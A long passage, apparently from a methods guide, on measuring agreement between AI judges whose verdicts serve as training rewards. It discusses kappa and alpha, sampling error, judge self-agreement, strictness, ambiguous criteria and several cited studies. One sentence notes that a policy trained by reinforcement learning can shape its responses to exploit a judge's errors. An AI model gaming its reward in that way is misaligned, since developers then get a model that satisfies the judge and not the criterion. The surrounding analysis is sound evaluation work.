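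Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, describe a milder hypothetical case, in which a judge scores 0.3 points lower than humans on a scale from 0 to 1. Its scores correlate at 0.95 with the human scores, but kappa is only 0.45. Han and colleagues would reject this judge. That makes sense if people will read the scores as grades, but less sense in GRPO, where a constant gap does no harm.

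The guessing judges and the judges with different readings have identical counts, so no statistic calculated from those counts can distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires further evidence, such as repeated verdicts on the same responses.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose each response has a right verdict, such as the one the developer would give after careful thought. When two judges agree on pass or fail, they are either both right or both wrong. When they disagree, exactly one is right. Their average accuracy is therefore the share of responses on which both are right, plus half the share on which they disagree. It is highest when every shared verdict is right:

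highest average accuracy = agreement + (1 − agreement) / 2 = (1 + agreement) / 2

At 50 percent agreement, the two judges' average accuracy can't exceed 75 percent. The judge chosen for training could still be right every time, provided the other is right only half the time. The pair with different readings is an example of this if the developer meant "suits a beginner" the way Judge A reads it.

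High agreement doesn't guarantee high accuracy. If every shared verdict is wrong, the judges' average accuracy is (1 − agreement) / 2, which is 25 percent at 50 percent agreement and zero at full agreement.

A more precise estimate needs an assumption about the errors. If both judges have accuracy a and their errors are independent, they are both right with probability a² and both wrong with probability (1 − a)²:

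agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

For a = 0.8, the agreement rate is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so two fairly good judges with a perfectly coherent criterion would disagree on almost a third of responses. Agreement of 50 percent requires a = 0.5, which means both judges would be no better than chance. If the accuracies can differ, at least one judge must still be at chance, but the other could be perfect.

| Agreement | Lowest possible average accuracy | Highest possible average accuracy | Accuracy if errors are independent and equally common |
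|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| 68% | 16% | 84% | 80% |
| 82% | 9% | 91% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The last column also assumes that the judges do at least as well as chance, and it probably makes real judges look better than they are, because they often share errors. Two judges that are each right 80 percent of the time will agree on 60 percent of responses if their errors never coincide and on 100 percent if they always do.

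The same reasoning shows why requiring perfect agreement is too strict. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to K judges, each with error rate e. The probability that they all agree on a response is (1 − e)^K + e^K. The paper applies this formula to an earlier benchmark that kept a criterion only if three judges gave matching verdicts on the outputs of all ten systems tested. About a quarter of the criteria met this rule. If errors are independent, an error rate of 4.5 percent is enough to produce that result, so the rule may have removed many sound criteria.

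When a developer has verdicts known to be correct, comparing the judges' verdicts with them gives better evidence than agreement between judges. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a text for users of document-coding software, Krippendorff ranks agreement between coders above one coder's consistency but below accuracy against a trusted standard. Such standards are rare, and Krippendorff points out that if one existed for all the data, nobody would need the coders.

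### Sampling error

With 100 responses, the 95 percent interval around a measured agreement of 50 percent runs from about 40 to 60 percent. It narrows to 43 to 57 percent with 200 responses and to 47 to 53 percent with 1,000. If both judges pass half the responses, the interval for kappa is twice as wide as the one for raw agreement, running from about −0.2 to 0.2 with 100 responses.

These figures assume that the responses are independent. In the worst case, the judges agree on either all or none of the four responses to each prompt. Then 200 responses carry no more information than 50 independent ones, and the interval widens to 36 to 64 percent.

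A hundred independent responses are enough to show that a criterion with 50 percent agreement is well short of 80 percent. Results close to a cut-off are harder to judge. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive judges are to the wording of their prompts, required the best judge on each task to exceed a minimum accuracy, set at 0.75 for factuality but only 0.40 for coherence. The best judge of coherence scored 0.452 on 250 items, but the interval around that score extended below 0.40.

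Hayes and Krippendorff recommend estimating the probability that the true alpha is below the required minimum. In the newspaper example, they recalculated alpha on 10,000 random resamples of the verdicts. The measured alpha was 0.76, with a 95 percent interval of 0.71 to 0.81. The true value had about a 1 percent chance of being below 0.70 and a 95 percent chance of being below 0.80, so the result would reassure a researcher who needed 0.70 but not one who needed 0.80. Hayes and Krippendorff dismiss the more common test of whether agreement is significantly above chance, because data can easily pass it and still be too unreliable to use.

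The required sample grows when one verdict is rare. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* gives a rule of thumb that each code should occur often enough to produce five agreements by chance. If both judges pass half the responses, 20 responses are enough. If each judge fails only 5 percent, they will agree on a fail by chance once in 400 responses, so meeting the rule takes 2,000 responses.

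### Conventional cut-offs

The best-known labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch. The last column shows the raw agreement each label corresponds to when two judges each pass half the responses.

| Kappa | Label | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Below 50% |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | 50 to 60% |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | About 60 to 70% |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | About 70 to 80% |
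| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | About 80 to 90% |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Above 90% |

Landis and Koch introduced the labels to keep their terms consistent while discussing the two neurologists. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for that one example. They gave no evidence that the bands separate data that are safe to use from data that are not.

Content analysts usually follow a stricter convention from Krippendorff. They rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard the rest. For a pass-or-fail criterion that half the responses meet, an alpha of 0.667 means 83 percent raw agreement, and 0.80 means 90 percent.

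The 0.80 cut-off at least has an argument behind it. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace it to Krippendorff's 1980 remark that, in content analysis, correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be statistically insignificant when the variables' reliability was below 0.80. That is a reason to want reliable data for correlations, but it doesn't establish how reliable a training reward needs to be. Krippendorff later described even 0.80 as a fairly low standard. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, from the University of York, sensibly says that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for.

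Research on AI judges often uses Landis and Koch's labels for kappa anyway. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* justifies its training judge partly by a kappa of 0.76 with human annotators, which counts as "substantial". In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a panel of judges reached a kappa of 0.30 with human experts. The researchers called this moderate, but on Landis and Koch's scale it is "fair". The reported margin was 0.20 either way, so the result is compatible with "slight", "fair" or "moderate".

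The choice of cut-off can determine which data are kept. In *Implications of Inter-Rater Agreement on a Student Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Schaer, Mayr and Mutschke, 2010), 73 students judged whether documents were relevant to ten search topics. Dropping topics with a kappa below 0.40 would have removed three. Dropping those on which the students were rarely unanimous would have removed five, including one with a kappa of 0.52. Fifteen students had judged that topic, and fifteen people are much less likely to be unanimous than two.

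One alternative to a fixed number is to compare judges with people. Han and colleagues measured kappa between human annotators, which averaged 0.80, and found that 27 of 54 AI judges came within one standard deviation of the human level or exceeded it. This method takes the difficulty of the task into account, but the margin is still a choice. Half a standard deviation would have admitted 18 judges, and 1.96 standard deviations would have admitted 33. Comparing judges with people is also a poor way to test a criterion, because an ambiguous criterion will divide people too, and judges that match low human agreement may only have reproduced the ambiguity.

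### Whether training needs a different bar

A low cut-off for agreement can be enough if the judges' errors are random, because training on many verdicts averages out some of the disagreement. If a judge errs at random on 20 percent of responses, it passes 80 percent of the responses that meet the criterion and 20 percent of those that don't. With a pass scored as 1 and a fail as 0, good responses still score higher on average, but the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6. The developer then needs more responses or more calls to the judge to make up for the noise.

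Two such judges would agree on 68 percent of responses. Two perfectly steady judges could also agree on 68 percent because they read the criterion differently, and then more verdicts wouldn't help. Averaging their verdicts would give half marks to any response that met only one reading, which the developer may not want.

Reidsma and Carletta used a simulation to test the difference between noise and patterns in coders' errors. They generated 3,000 items with known labels and corrupted the labels to imitate human coders. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 200 levels of corruption that covered kappas from 0 to 1. When the coders' errors were random, the network learned to ignore them even at very low kappas, and its output matched the true labels more often than the corrupted ones.

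The results were very different when the coders overused one label. The network learned to overuse it too, and its measured performance looked better than it really was because the test labels contained the same error. When the true pattern in the data was very strong, this happened only below a kappa of about 0.55. When the true pattern was weak, it could happen even above 0.80. Reidsma and Carletta conclude that no single threshold can work and that researchers should look for patterns in the disagreements.

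The simulation's network only imitated labels, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning can change its responses to exploit a judge's errors. Patterns in those errors therefore probably matter at least as much in reinforcement learning as they did in the simulation. The simulation also doesn't show that random noise is harmless in GRPO, because GRPO can magnify it.

No published standard appears to set 50 percent raw agreement between two judges as the bar for training on a criterion. The closest rule, in *RAR^2*, also uses one half but applies it to a different quantity. The method asks one judge for several verdicts on each response and averages them. These averages vary partly because the responses differ and partly because the judge is inconsistent. *RAR^2* requires stable differences between responses to account for at least half of this variance, so that the signal is at least as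 large as the remaining noise. It drops a criterion if the estimated probability of meeting this bar is too low.

Averaging K verdicts divides the judge's noise by K, so a criterion can reach the bar even when single verdicts are noisy. If a judge passes half the responses overall and gives five verdicts on each, a criterion reaches the bar when two verdicts on the same response match about 58 percent of the time. With only two verdicts per response, they would have to match about 67 percent of the time. The filter seems to help, since two policies trained with it scored on average 3.1 and 3.7 points higher than policies trained on every criterion. But it never compares the judge with another one, so a criterion could easily pass if the judge reads it in a consistent but unusual way.

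Chen and colleagues tried a cut-off of 0.50 on agreement itself, but for evaluation, not training. They estimated how often all the judges agreed under each criterion and kept the criteria above a cut-off, which they varied from 0.50 to 0.80. On a set of legal tasks, the kappa between the judges' majority verdict and human verdicts was 0.604 with no filter, 0.661 with the cut-off at 0.50 and 0.743 at 0.80. Agreement with human verdicts kept rising as the cut-off rose, so the results give no reason to stop at 0.50. However, the stricter cut-off left only 286 of 624 criteria on one set of financial tasks.

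Chen and colleagues' cut-off of 0.50 is also stricter than it looks. It requires all three judges to agree on half the responses, and three judges guessing pass or fail at random would do so on only 25 percent. With only two judges, random guessing would produce agreement on half. Chen and colleagues warn that their filter needs at least three judges to be informative, and it brought no gain on the two benchmarks where they had only two judges.

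The 50 percent bar is therefore a rule of thumb. It is useful as a warning for pass-or-fail verdicts, because a criterion at or below it falls short of every convention described here. Agreement above 50 percent is much less informative. If each judge passes half the responses and the two agree 60 percent of the time, kappa is only 0.20.

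## Telling an ambiguous criterion from an unsteady or lenient judge

When two judges often disagree, the criterion may be ambiguous, a judge may be unsteady, or one judge may be stricter than the other. A developer can usually narrow down the cause with the verdicts already collected and a few hundred more calls to the judges. The developer first checks whether each judge repeats its own verdicts more often than the two judges agree. The developer then compares their pass rates, reads their reasons for split verdicts, and tests both on responses where the right verdict is obvious.

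### Whether each judge agrees with itself

Self-agreement is how often a judge repeats its own verdict when asked again about the same response. Suppose each judge has a usual verdict on every response and gives it 90 percent of the time. Two of its verdicts on one response match if both are the usual one (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or neither is (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so its self-agreement is 0.82.

Suppose the two judges' usual verdicts match on half the responses and are opposed on the rest. On the first half, they agree 82 percent of the time. On the second half, they agree only when exactly one of them departs from its usual verdict, which happens 18 percent of the time. Overall agreement is therefore 0.50. Two guessing judges would also agree with each other half the time, but their self-agreement would be 0.50 as well. The guessing pair and the pair that reads the criterion differently had identical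 counts in the previous section, but repeated verdicts distinguish them.

Self-agreement also limits agreement between judges. If two equally steady judges always had the same usual verdict, they would agree with each other as often as with themselves. In the earlier example, two judges applied "suits a beginner" to 200 responses and disagreed on 60. If each had a self-agreement of 0.94, unsteadiness alone would explain about 12 disagreements, and most of the other 48 would probably recur if the developer reran the test. If each had a self-agreement of only 0.70, unsteadiness could explain all 60, and the developer would need steadier judges before drawing any conclusion about the criterion.

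Judges can be very unsteady. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, had three open-weight models grade the same texts three times with the same prompt and settings. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source article, each model's alpha between its three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench's paired comparisons, the alphas were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56, respectively. Even Qwen 3 gave the same answer on all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases.

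Newer judges can be much steadier and still disagree with each other. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), a trial of rewriting contested criteria, used five judges from three companies and repeated part of the grading three times. On pass-or-fail criteria from the medical benchmark HealthBench, two runs of the same judge differed in 0 to 8.6 percent of cases, depending on the judge. Alpha between the five judges was still only 0.375, so unsteadiness probably explains little of their disagreement.

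An ambiguous criterion can lower even a steady judge's self-agreement, because the judge may apply one reading on the first call and another on the second. To check for this, the developer can compare the judge's self-agreement under several criteria on the same responses. The judge is probably unsteady if its self-agreement is low under all of them, but the criterion may be ambiguous if self-agreement is low under that one alone.

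Haldar and Hockenmaier's results illustrate the second pattern. When rating summaries from 1 to 5, the DeepSeek and Qwen models were fairly consistent with themselves on coherence and factual consistency, but very inconsistent on fluency. Haldar and Hockenmaier ask whether the models or the task caused the inconsistency. Since the same models were steadier on the other two criteria, something about fluency must contribute. The cause may be the concept itself or the sample, because alpha tends to be low when nearly every summary deserves the same score.

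Setting the temperature to 0 makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable but doesn't reduce its uncertainty. A judge that gives pass and fail equal probability may return the same verdict every time at temperature 0, yet change it if the prompt changes slightly. Haldar and Hockenmaier also found that turning off random sampling didn't improve accuracy. Measured against human labels on the summary task, the models scored 0.2 to 0.7 points below their average single run with sampling off, and 1.2 to 2.5 points above it with a majority vote over three runs.

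For a judge at temperature 0, small changes to the prompt are therefore a better test than exact repeats. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tested seven judges this way. They added typos, added line breaks or replaced a few words with synonyms. They then fitted a model from educational testing, in which the probability that a response gets a score of at least k is

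P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (q − b_k)))

q is the underlying quality of the response, b_k is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a score of k or more, and a is how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality. A strict judge has high b_k values, and a judge whose scores are mostly noise has a low a. Choi and colleagues estimated a and b_k separately for each version of the prompt but kept q the same for all versions.

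Choi and colleagues used the fitted model to calculate two measures. The first is how much the judge's scoring varies between versions of the prompt, which should be at most 0.10. The second, marginal reliability, is the share of variance in the estimated qualities that reflects real differences between responses, and it should be at least 0.70. If only the first measure misses its threshold, the judge is sensitive to the wording of its prompt. They attribute low marginal reliability to fundamental limits of the judge model.

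Their data suggest that the criterion can also be responsible. When the seven judges rated chatbot dialogues for understandability, marginal reliability was between 0.34 and 0.53. When they rated the same dialogues for coherence, it was between 0.79 and 0.86. Since all seven were much less reliable on one criterion than on the other, the models are unlikely to be the only cause. Understandability was a yes-or-no rating, which carries less information than the three-point scale used for coherence, but groundedness was also yes-or-no and its reliability was 0.70 to 0.73.

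Choi and colleagues then gave the judges more detailed instructions. Variation between versions of the prompt fell in 25 of the 35 combinations of judge and criterion, but the marginal reliability of the understandability ratings stayed below 0.70 for every judge. The added detail made the judges less sensitive to trivial changes in wording without making their understandability ratings a good measure.

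### Whether one judge is simply stricter

If two steady judges differ only in strictness, then whenever they disagree, the lenient judge passes the response and the strict one fails it. In the 200-response example, 40 responses passed only with Judge A and 20 passed only with Judge B. Making Judge A stricter could remove the first 40 disagreements but not the other 20, because Judge A already fails those responses.

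Rao and Callison-Burch used two judges to grade AI research agents, and the judges disagreed on 600 of 2,793 verdicts. In 452 cases, Gemini 3 Flash passed the response and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed it. Gemini was clearly more lenient, but making it stricter would not remove the other 148 disagreements, in which it failed a response that Claude passed. These figures combine 931 criteria, so a developer testing one criterion should count the disagreements in each direction for that criterion alone.

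A better test is to ask the judges for scores and see whether moving one judge's cut-off removes the disagreement. Suppose Judge A scores the 200 responses from 1 to 5, with 3 as the pass mark:

| Judge A's score | Responses | Judge B passes | Judge B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 4 | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| 3 | 35 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 1 | 30 | 8 | 22 |

Raising Judge A's pass mark to 4 resolves 25 disagreements but creates 10 new ones, so the judges disagree on 45 responses instead of 60. Agreement rises from 70 to 77.5 percent, and kappa from 0.38 to 0.55. No other pass mark does better. Strictness therefore explains about a quarter of the disagreements. The rest need another explanation, because if the judges had ranked the responses identically, some pass mark would have produced nearly full agreement.

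The developer should choose the new pass mark on one half of the responses and measure agreement on the other half. Otherwise the improvement will look slightly too large, because the developer picked the pass mark to suit the same data. A quicker check is to compare alpha with a rank correlation, as *MÖVE* did.

Choi and colleagues made a similar comparison between AI judges and people. For the coherence of summaries, the quality the models inferred rose steadily with the human scores but at a different rate, which the researchers interpret as measuring the same thing on a different scale. For the visual quality of edited images, the inferred quality levelled off or fell as the human scores rose. The models may have been judging something different, and changing the cut-off would not correct that.

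Pass rates can differ because judges interpret a criterion differently. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six judges assessed advice on matters such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the responses unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice at all. GPT-4o-mini gave the same safety verdict on every response in all six languages tested. Haiku's explanations suggest that it takes "safe" to depend partly on who gives the advice, whereas the other judges may have considered only the advice itself. Someone who saw only the pass rates would take Haiku for a strict judge.

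GPT-4o-mini's perfect consistency in that test is also a reason to look at self-agreement and pass rates together, because a judge that passes everything will always agree with itself.

### How a longer list of rules changes a judge's strictness

A judge's strictness also depends on how the developer presents the criterion. Liao and colleagues tested six judges on 500 scenarios with 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. In one format, the judge saw a single rule, plus any rules needed to interpret it. In the other, it saw all 57 rules and gave a verdict on each. Liao and colleagues made every call five times so that they wouldn't mistake ordinary unsteadiness for an effect of the format.

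Depending on the judge, 65 to 79 percent of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the two formats. In nearly all of these cases, judges found fewer violations when they saw the whole list. Many of the largest differences were on style rules, such as "Be warm", where a little leniency does little harm. But seeing the whole list also made all six judges more lenient about a rule against pursuing objectives other than those the model was given.

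In another of Liao and colleagues' examples, a user who felt "a bit buzzed" asked about taking over from a drunker driver, and the AI told the user to do so. GPT-OSS-120B reasoned that this could be encouraging something illegal when it was given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but decided that the AI was encouraging safe behaviour when it was given all 57 rules. It may have weighed one rule against another in the second case, without any instruction about which should prevail.

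Liao and colleagues also compared the judge's verdict on the whole ruleset with what its separate verdicts on each rule implied, counting the ruleset as violated if any rule was. The two conflicted in 10 to 30 percent of scenarios with two rules and in 40 to 80 percent with all 57. Some of that rise may come from errors in the separate verdicts. If a judge wrongly finds a violation in 1 percent of separate calls, and its errors are independent, 57 calls will produce at least one false violation in 44 percent of scenarios. This accumulation of errors doesn't explain the shifts on individual rules, because those compare violation rates one rule at a time.

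When the judges gave all 57 verdicts in the same call, their overall verdict almost always matched those verdicts, so the change must have come from how they judged the individual rules rather than how they combined the results.

Liao and colleagues tested whether the judge or the rules caused inconsistent verdicts by changing one and holding the other fixed. Training one judge, Gemma 4 31B, to match its own separate verdicts reduced its conflict rate from 71 to 38 percent. With the original judge, they tried two revised rulesets that stated which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. Under these rulesets, 18 and 21 percent of scenarios went from inconsistent to consistent, and 4 percent went the other way. Because both changes helped, they conclude that the judge and the wording each contribute to the inconsistency.

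Simply requiring judges to go through the rules one by one and give a verdict on each was less dependable. It reduced conflicts for three judges and increased them for two. The developer should therefore compare each judge's pass rates in the two formats when rerunning part of the sample in the training format.

### Reading the reasons for split verdicts

The reasons that judges give can show what the counts cannot. The developer should read the responses on which the judges' usual verdicts differ and sort the reasons into slips, different cut-offs and different readings. These invented reasons for "suits a beginner" show the difference:

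| Cause | Judge A passes the response because | Judge B fails the response because |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | it defines hydrogen bonds | it never defines hydrogen bonds, although its second sentence does |
| Different cut-offs | it leaves only one term undefined | it leaves a term undefined |
| Different readings | it explains density, which a newcomer needs | it uses technical words, even though it defines them |

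Slips are the easiest to identify, because the developer can check the judge's reason against the response. Judges have different cut-offs when they notice the same feature but disagree about how much of it is acceptable, and different readings when they look for different features. If the same two readings recur across many responses, the criterion is probably ambiguous, whereas scattered slips are evidence more about the judge than about the criterion.

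Removing the judges' names before sorting their reasons helps, because a developer who already thinks one judge is careless will tend to find slips in its reasons. Having a second person sort some of the reasons separately also helps, because the categories are themselves criteria that two people may apply differently.

The reasons a judge gives may be rationalisations, so a guess about how it reads the criterion should also predict its verdicts on new responses. If Judge B fails responses for using technical words, it should fail a helpful answer that defines its technical terms and pass an unhelpful one written in plain words.

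### Responses with an obvious verdict

That prediction is easy to test with responses written for the purpose. The developer needs some that pass or fail on every reasonable reading, and some on which the suspected readings give different verdicts:

| Answer to "Why does ice float?" | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Explains density in plain words | pass | pass |
| Uses undefined jargon and never explains density | fail | fail |
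| Uses plain words and never explains density | fail | pass |
| Explains density with technical terms that it defines | pass | fail |

A competent judge should get the first two answers right whichever reading it follows. If it doesn't, its disagreements on ordinary responses are poor evidence against the criterion. The last two, the mixed answers, distinguish the readings. Different readings would produce the pattern in the table. A merely strict judge would tend to fail both mixed answers, and a lenient one would tend to pass both. An unsteady judge would change its verdicts between calls.

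One response of each kind is not enough. A judge that gets all 20 obvious cases right could still have an error rate of up to about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The obvious cases should also vary in topic and length, or the judge may get them all right for the same irrelevant reason.

Han and Kim ran a check like this before their main experiment. They wrote 30 items, five clearly good and five clearly bad for each of three datasets, and required every judge to score the good ones higher. The check exposed a problem with a HealthBench criterion they label C31. A response meets this criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information, so the judge has to mark "criteria_met" as false when the response asks follow-up questions.

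In the test item, the user says a clinic's directory lists Desk Azure as the place to collect a printed visit summary, and asks where to go. The good response names Desk Azure. The bad one asks which desk the directory names and which document the user is collecting. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the bad response fails the first step because it asks follow-up questions. It then marked the criterion as met, adding in brackets that this meant the response "fails the rubric requirement". GPT-6 Luna, at its lowest reasoning setting, also passed the bad response, but returned only a score, so its reasons are unknown.

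Han and Kim describe this as an ambiguity in how a negated criterion maps to an output. But the criterion states which output to give, so only one reading fits its text, and Haiku's mistake was a slip. The wording makes the slip easy, because a judge that answers yes to the question in the criterion has to report "false". A developer should probably change the wording even though it isn't strictly ambiguous.

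The example also shows why obvious cases are worth including when agreement is high. Both judges passed both responses, so they agreed completely on this pair but got half their verdicts wrong. Haiku was also the steadiest judge on the panel, changing no verdicts when Han and Kim repeated their HealthBench grading. Neither agreement between judges nor consistency across repeated runs would have revealed the error. But this was a single item written for a test, so it doesn't show how often judges invert negated criteria in practice.

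### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Judges may also disagree because a response could reasonably either pass or fail. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study such tasks in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They later used the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater could consider several ratings of the same item correct.

When judges must choose between pass and fail, an ambiguous criterion can look like a difference in strictness. Suppose two judges assess the same 200 responses and agree that 60 should clearly pass, 60 should clearly fail, and the other 80 could reasonably get either verdict. Judge A passes all 80 and Judge B fails them all. Their verdicts match on 60 percent of the responses, for a kappa of 0.31, and Judge A is the more lenient in every disagreement. The judges agree completely about which verdicts are reasonable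 but have no shared rule for the doubtful cases. The tests described so far would nevertheless classify their disagreement as a difference in strictness.

Judges can also agree when the criterion is ambiguous. If both pass a response whenever they are in doubt, they agree on all 200 responses, even though the criterion leaves 80 of them undecided.

Guerdan and colleagues model a rater's choice in stages. The rater starts with a set of ratings that would seem reasonable on careful thought. A lapse of attention may change that set, and then the rater picks one rating from it. In their notation, the distribution of choices for an item is

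O = F × E × θ

where θ is the distribution of reasonable sets across raters, E gives the probabilities of errors, and F gives the probabilities of choosing each rating from a set. They prove that, even with no errors, nobody can work back from O to θ unless the response options include one for every possible set. Pass and fail are two options, but there are three possible sets: only pass, only fail, and both. Adding a third option, "either verdict is reasonable", fixes the problem. It does the same job as the label "depends on the reading" suggested earlier for collecting verdicts.

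Another solution is to ask judges to list every verdict they consider reasonable. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that one human rating per item, on a task with enough options, selected as good a judge as three forced-choice ratings per item. In the published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, they tested nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected by agreement with forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than judges selected with lists of reasonable ratings. These experiments compared judges with people, but two AI judges forced to choose between reasonable verdicts can also choose differently.

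A judge can overuse the extra option to avoid hard decisions. If it calls many of the obvious cases undecided, its undecided verdicts on ordinary responses are weak evidence that the criterion is ambiguous.

### Disagreement on principle

People can also disagree because each is confident in a different standard. An "either" option won't reveal this kind of disagreement, since none of them is unsure.

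In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about conditions such as depression and psychosis. They practised and discussed their differences in a 90-minute session, then scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using written descriptions of every level. Agreement was still poor. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variance in the ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below a conventional minimum of 0.40.

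The psychiatrists agreed least on "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", the factor for how clearly a response states the limits of an AI. Its alpha was −0.20, so they agreed less often than chance would predict. One of them, Rater C, scored 92 percent of the responses as 2. Rater A mostly gave scores between 3 and 5, and when Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave a 2 in 96 percent of cases.

From the numbers alone, Rater C could have been unusually strict or could have stopped paying attention. The interviews suggested that Rater C was applying a different standard. Rater C gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, reasoning that an AI can't know a user's culture, isolation or access to care. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The three psychiatrists also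 had different general priorities, which were avoiding harm, keeping the person engaged and respecting cultural context.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that these differences are principled and that better measurement would not remove them. The interviews support this for the boundaries factor. But each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study could not measure how consistent each rater was, and some of the disagreement on other factors may be ordinary inconsistency. There were also only three raters, and they explained their ratings afterward.

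Part of the disagreement could still come from the wording. The three psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a response meets the criterion "The response states that it comes from an AI and not a professional", because it is easy to check. But Rater A could apply that criterion correctly and still think it is the wrong one. With clearer wording, raters can therefore agree on verdicts while still disagreeing about what a good response is.

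A developer can use this difference as a test. After identifying two readings, they write each as a separate criterion and have both judges apply both. If the judges agree under each version, they can apply either reading, and the original wording left the choice open. People who know the subject should decide whether that choice is trivial or contested. It can have serious consequences, since the psychiatrists disagreed more about responses that might support suicidal thoughts than about responses concerning attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. If the judges still disagree under the explicit versions, the wording is still unclear or at least one judge can't apply it.

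### Readings that both judges miss

The diagnosis can show that a criterion has two readings, but not which one the developer meant. Han and Kim make this point about any method that relies only on judges' verdicts.

The method also depends on the judges disagreeing. If both read a criterion the same way, no split verdicts will point to another reasonable reading. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found an example in Thailand's bar examination. Three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 essays from 0 to 10, five on each of three questions. For each question, they all had the same official marking rules and model answer.

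The examiners agreed fairly well on two of the questions, with an alpha of 0.75, but on the third their alpha was −0.34. The marking rules didn't specify how to score an essay that reached the correct conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such essays 6 to 8 points and the other gave them 1 or 2. Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings of the rules coherent, one treating the missing citation as a minor gap and the other as a failure of reasoning.

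Of the 26 models, 22 scored the contested essays in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three scored between the lenient and strict ranges. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, and its scores weren't consistently within the strict range. A developer who picked two of the models at random would most likely have got two that followed the lenient reading of the marking rules, and might have concluded that the rules were clear.

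The finding rests on three contested essays and one dissenting examiner, so it doesn't show how common missed readings are. But adding judges would not have solved the problem here, because none of the 26 models reproduced the strict reading, even though they came from several companies and ranged from small to very large.

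## Agreement rates found for different kinds of criteria

In their 2025 stress test of OpenAI's Model Spec, Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label 5,000 responses as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and counted the last two together as problematic. Pairs of judges agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 percent of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42.

Claude flagged 48.1 percent of the responses as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5 percent and Gemini flagged 36.5 percent. Together with the raw agreement, these rates give Cohen's kappa for each pair and the share of responses that only one of the two flagged:

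| Pair | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa | Flagged by one judge only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and o3 | 67.5% | 50.6% | 0.34 | Claude 22.5%, o3 9.9% |
| Claude and Gemini | 72.4% | 50.5% | 0.44 | Claude 19.6%, Gemini 8.0% |
| o3 and Gemini | 76.8% | 53.9% | 0.50 | o3 11.1%, Gemini 12.1% |

Claude was stricter than o3 and Gemini, but that can't explain the 8 to 10 percent of responses in each pairing that Claude passed and the other judge flagged. o3 and Gemini flagged nearly the same share of responses but disagreed on 23 percent, so differences in strictness explain hardly any of their disagreement.

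Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to differences in interpretation, and they give examples. In one, a parent asked for a home science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college, and the AI supplied it. o3 passed the response because it contained no scientific falsehoods, while Claude failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The Spec's principle of factual accuracy doesn't make clear whether an omission can violate it.

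Another of their cases is less convincing. A user asked for a bank's loan-approval algorithm, and the AI said it had no access to one but gave a simplified educational example. o3 failed the response for giving financial advice without a disclaimer, and Claude passed it. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about when the Spec requires disclaimers. But in the quoted reasons, Claude discusses proprietary information and never mentions the rule on regulated advice, so it may have overlooked the rule, as a later Claude model apparently did in the melatonin case.

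These disagreements had a large effect on the results. In the scenarios where OpenAI's own models differed most, all five models failed 9.7 percent of the time if a majority of judges had to object to each response, and 49.4 percent of the time if one objection was enough.

The agreement rates probably understate how often the judges would agree about ordinary conversations, because the test requests were designed to force conflicts between values. Zhang and colleagues drew random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request asks for an exciting story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral lesson.

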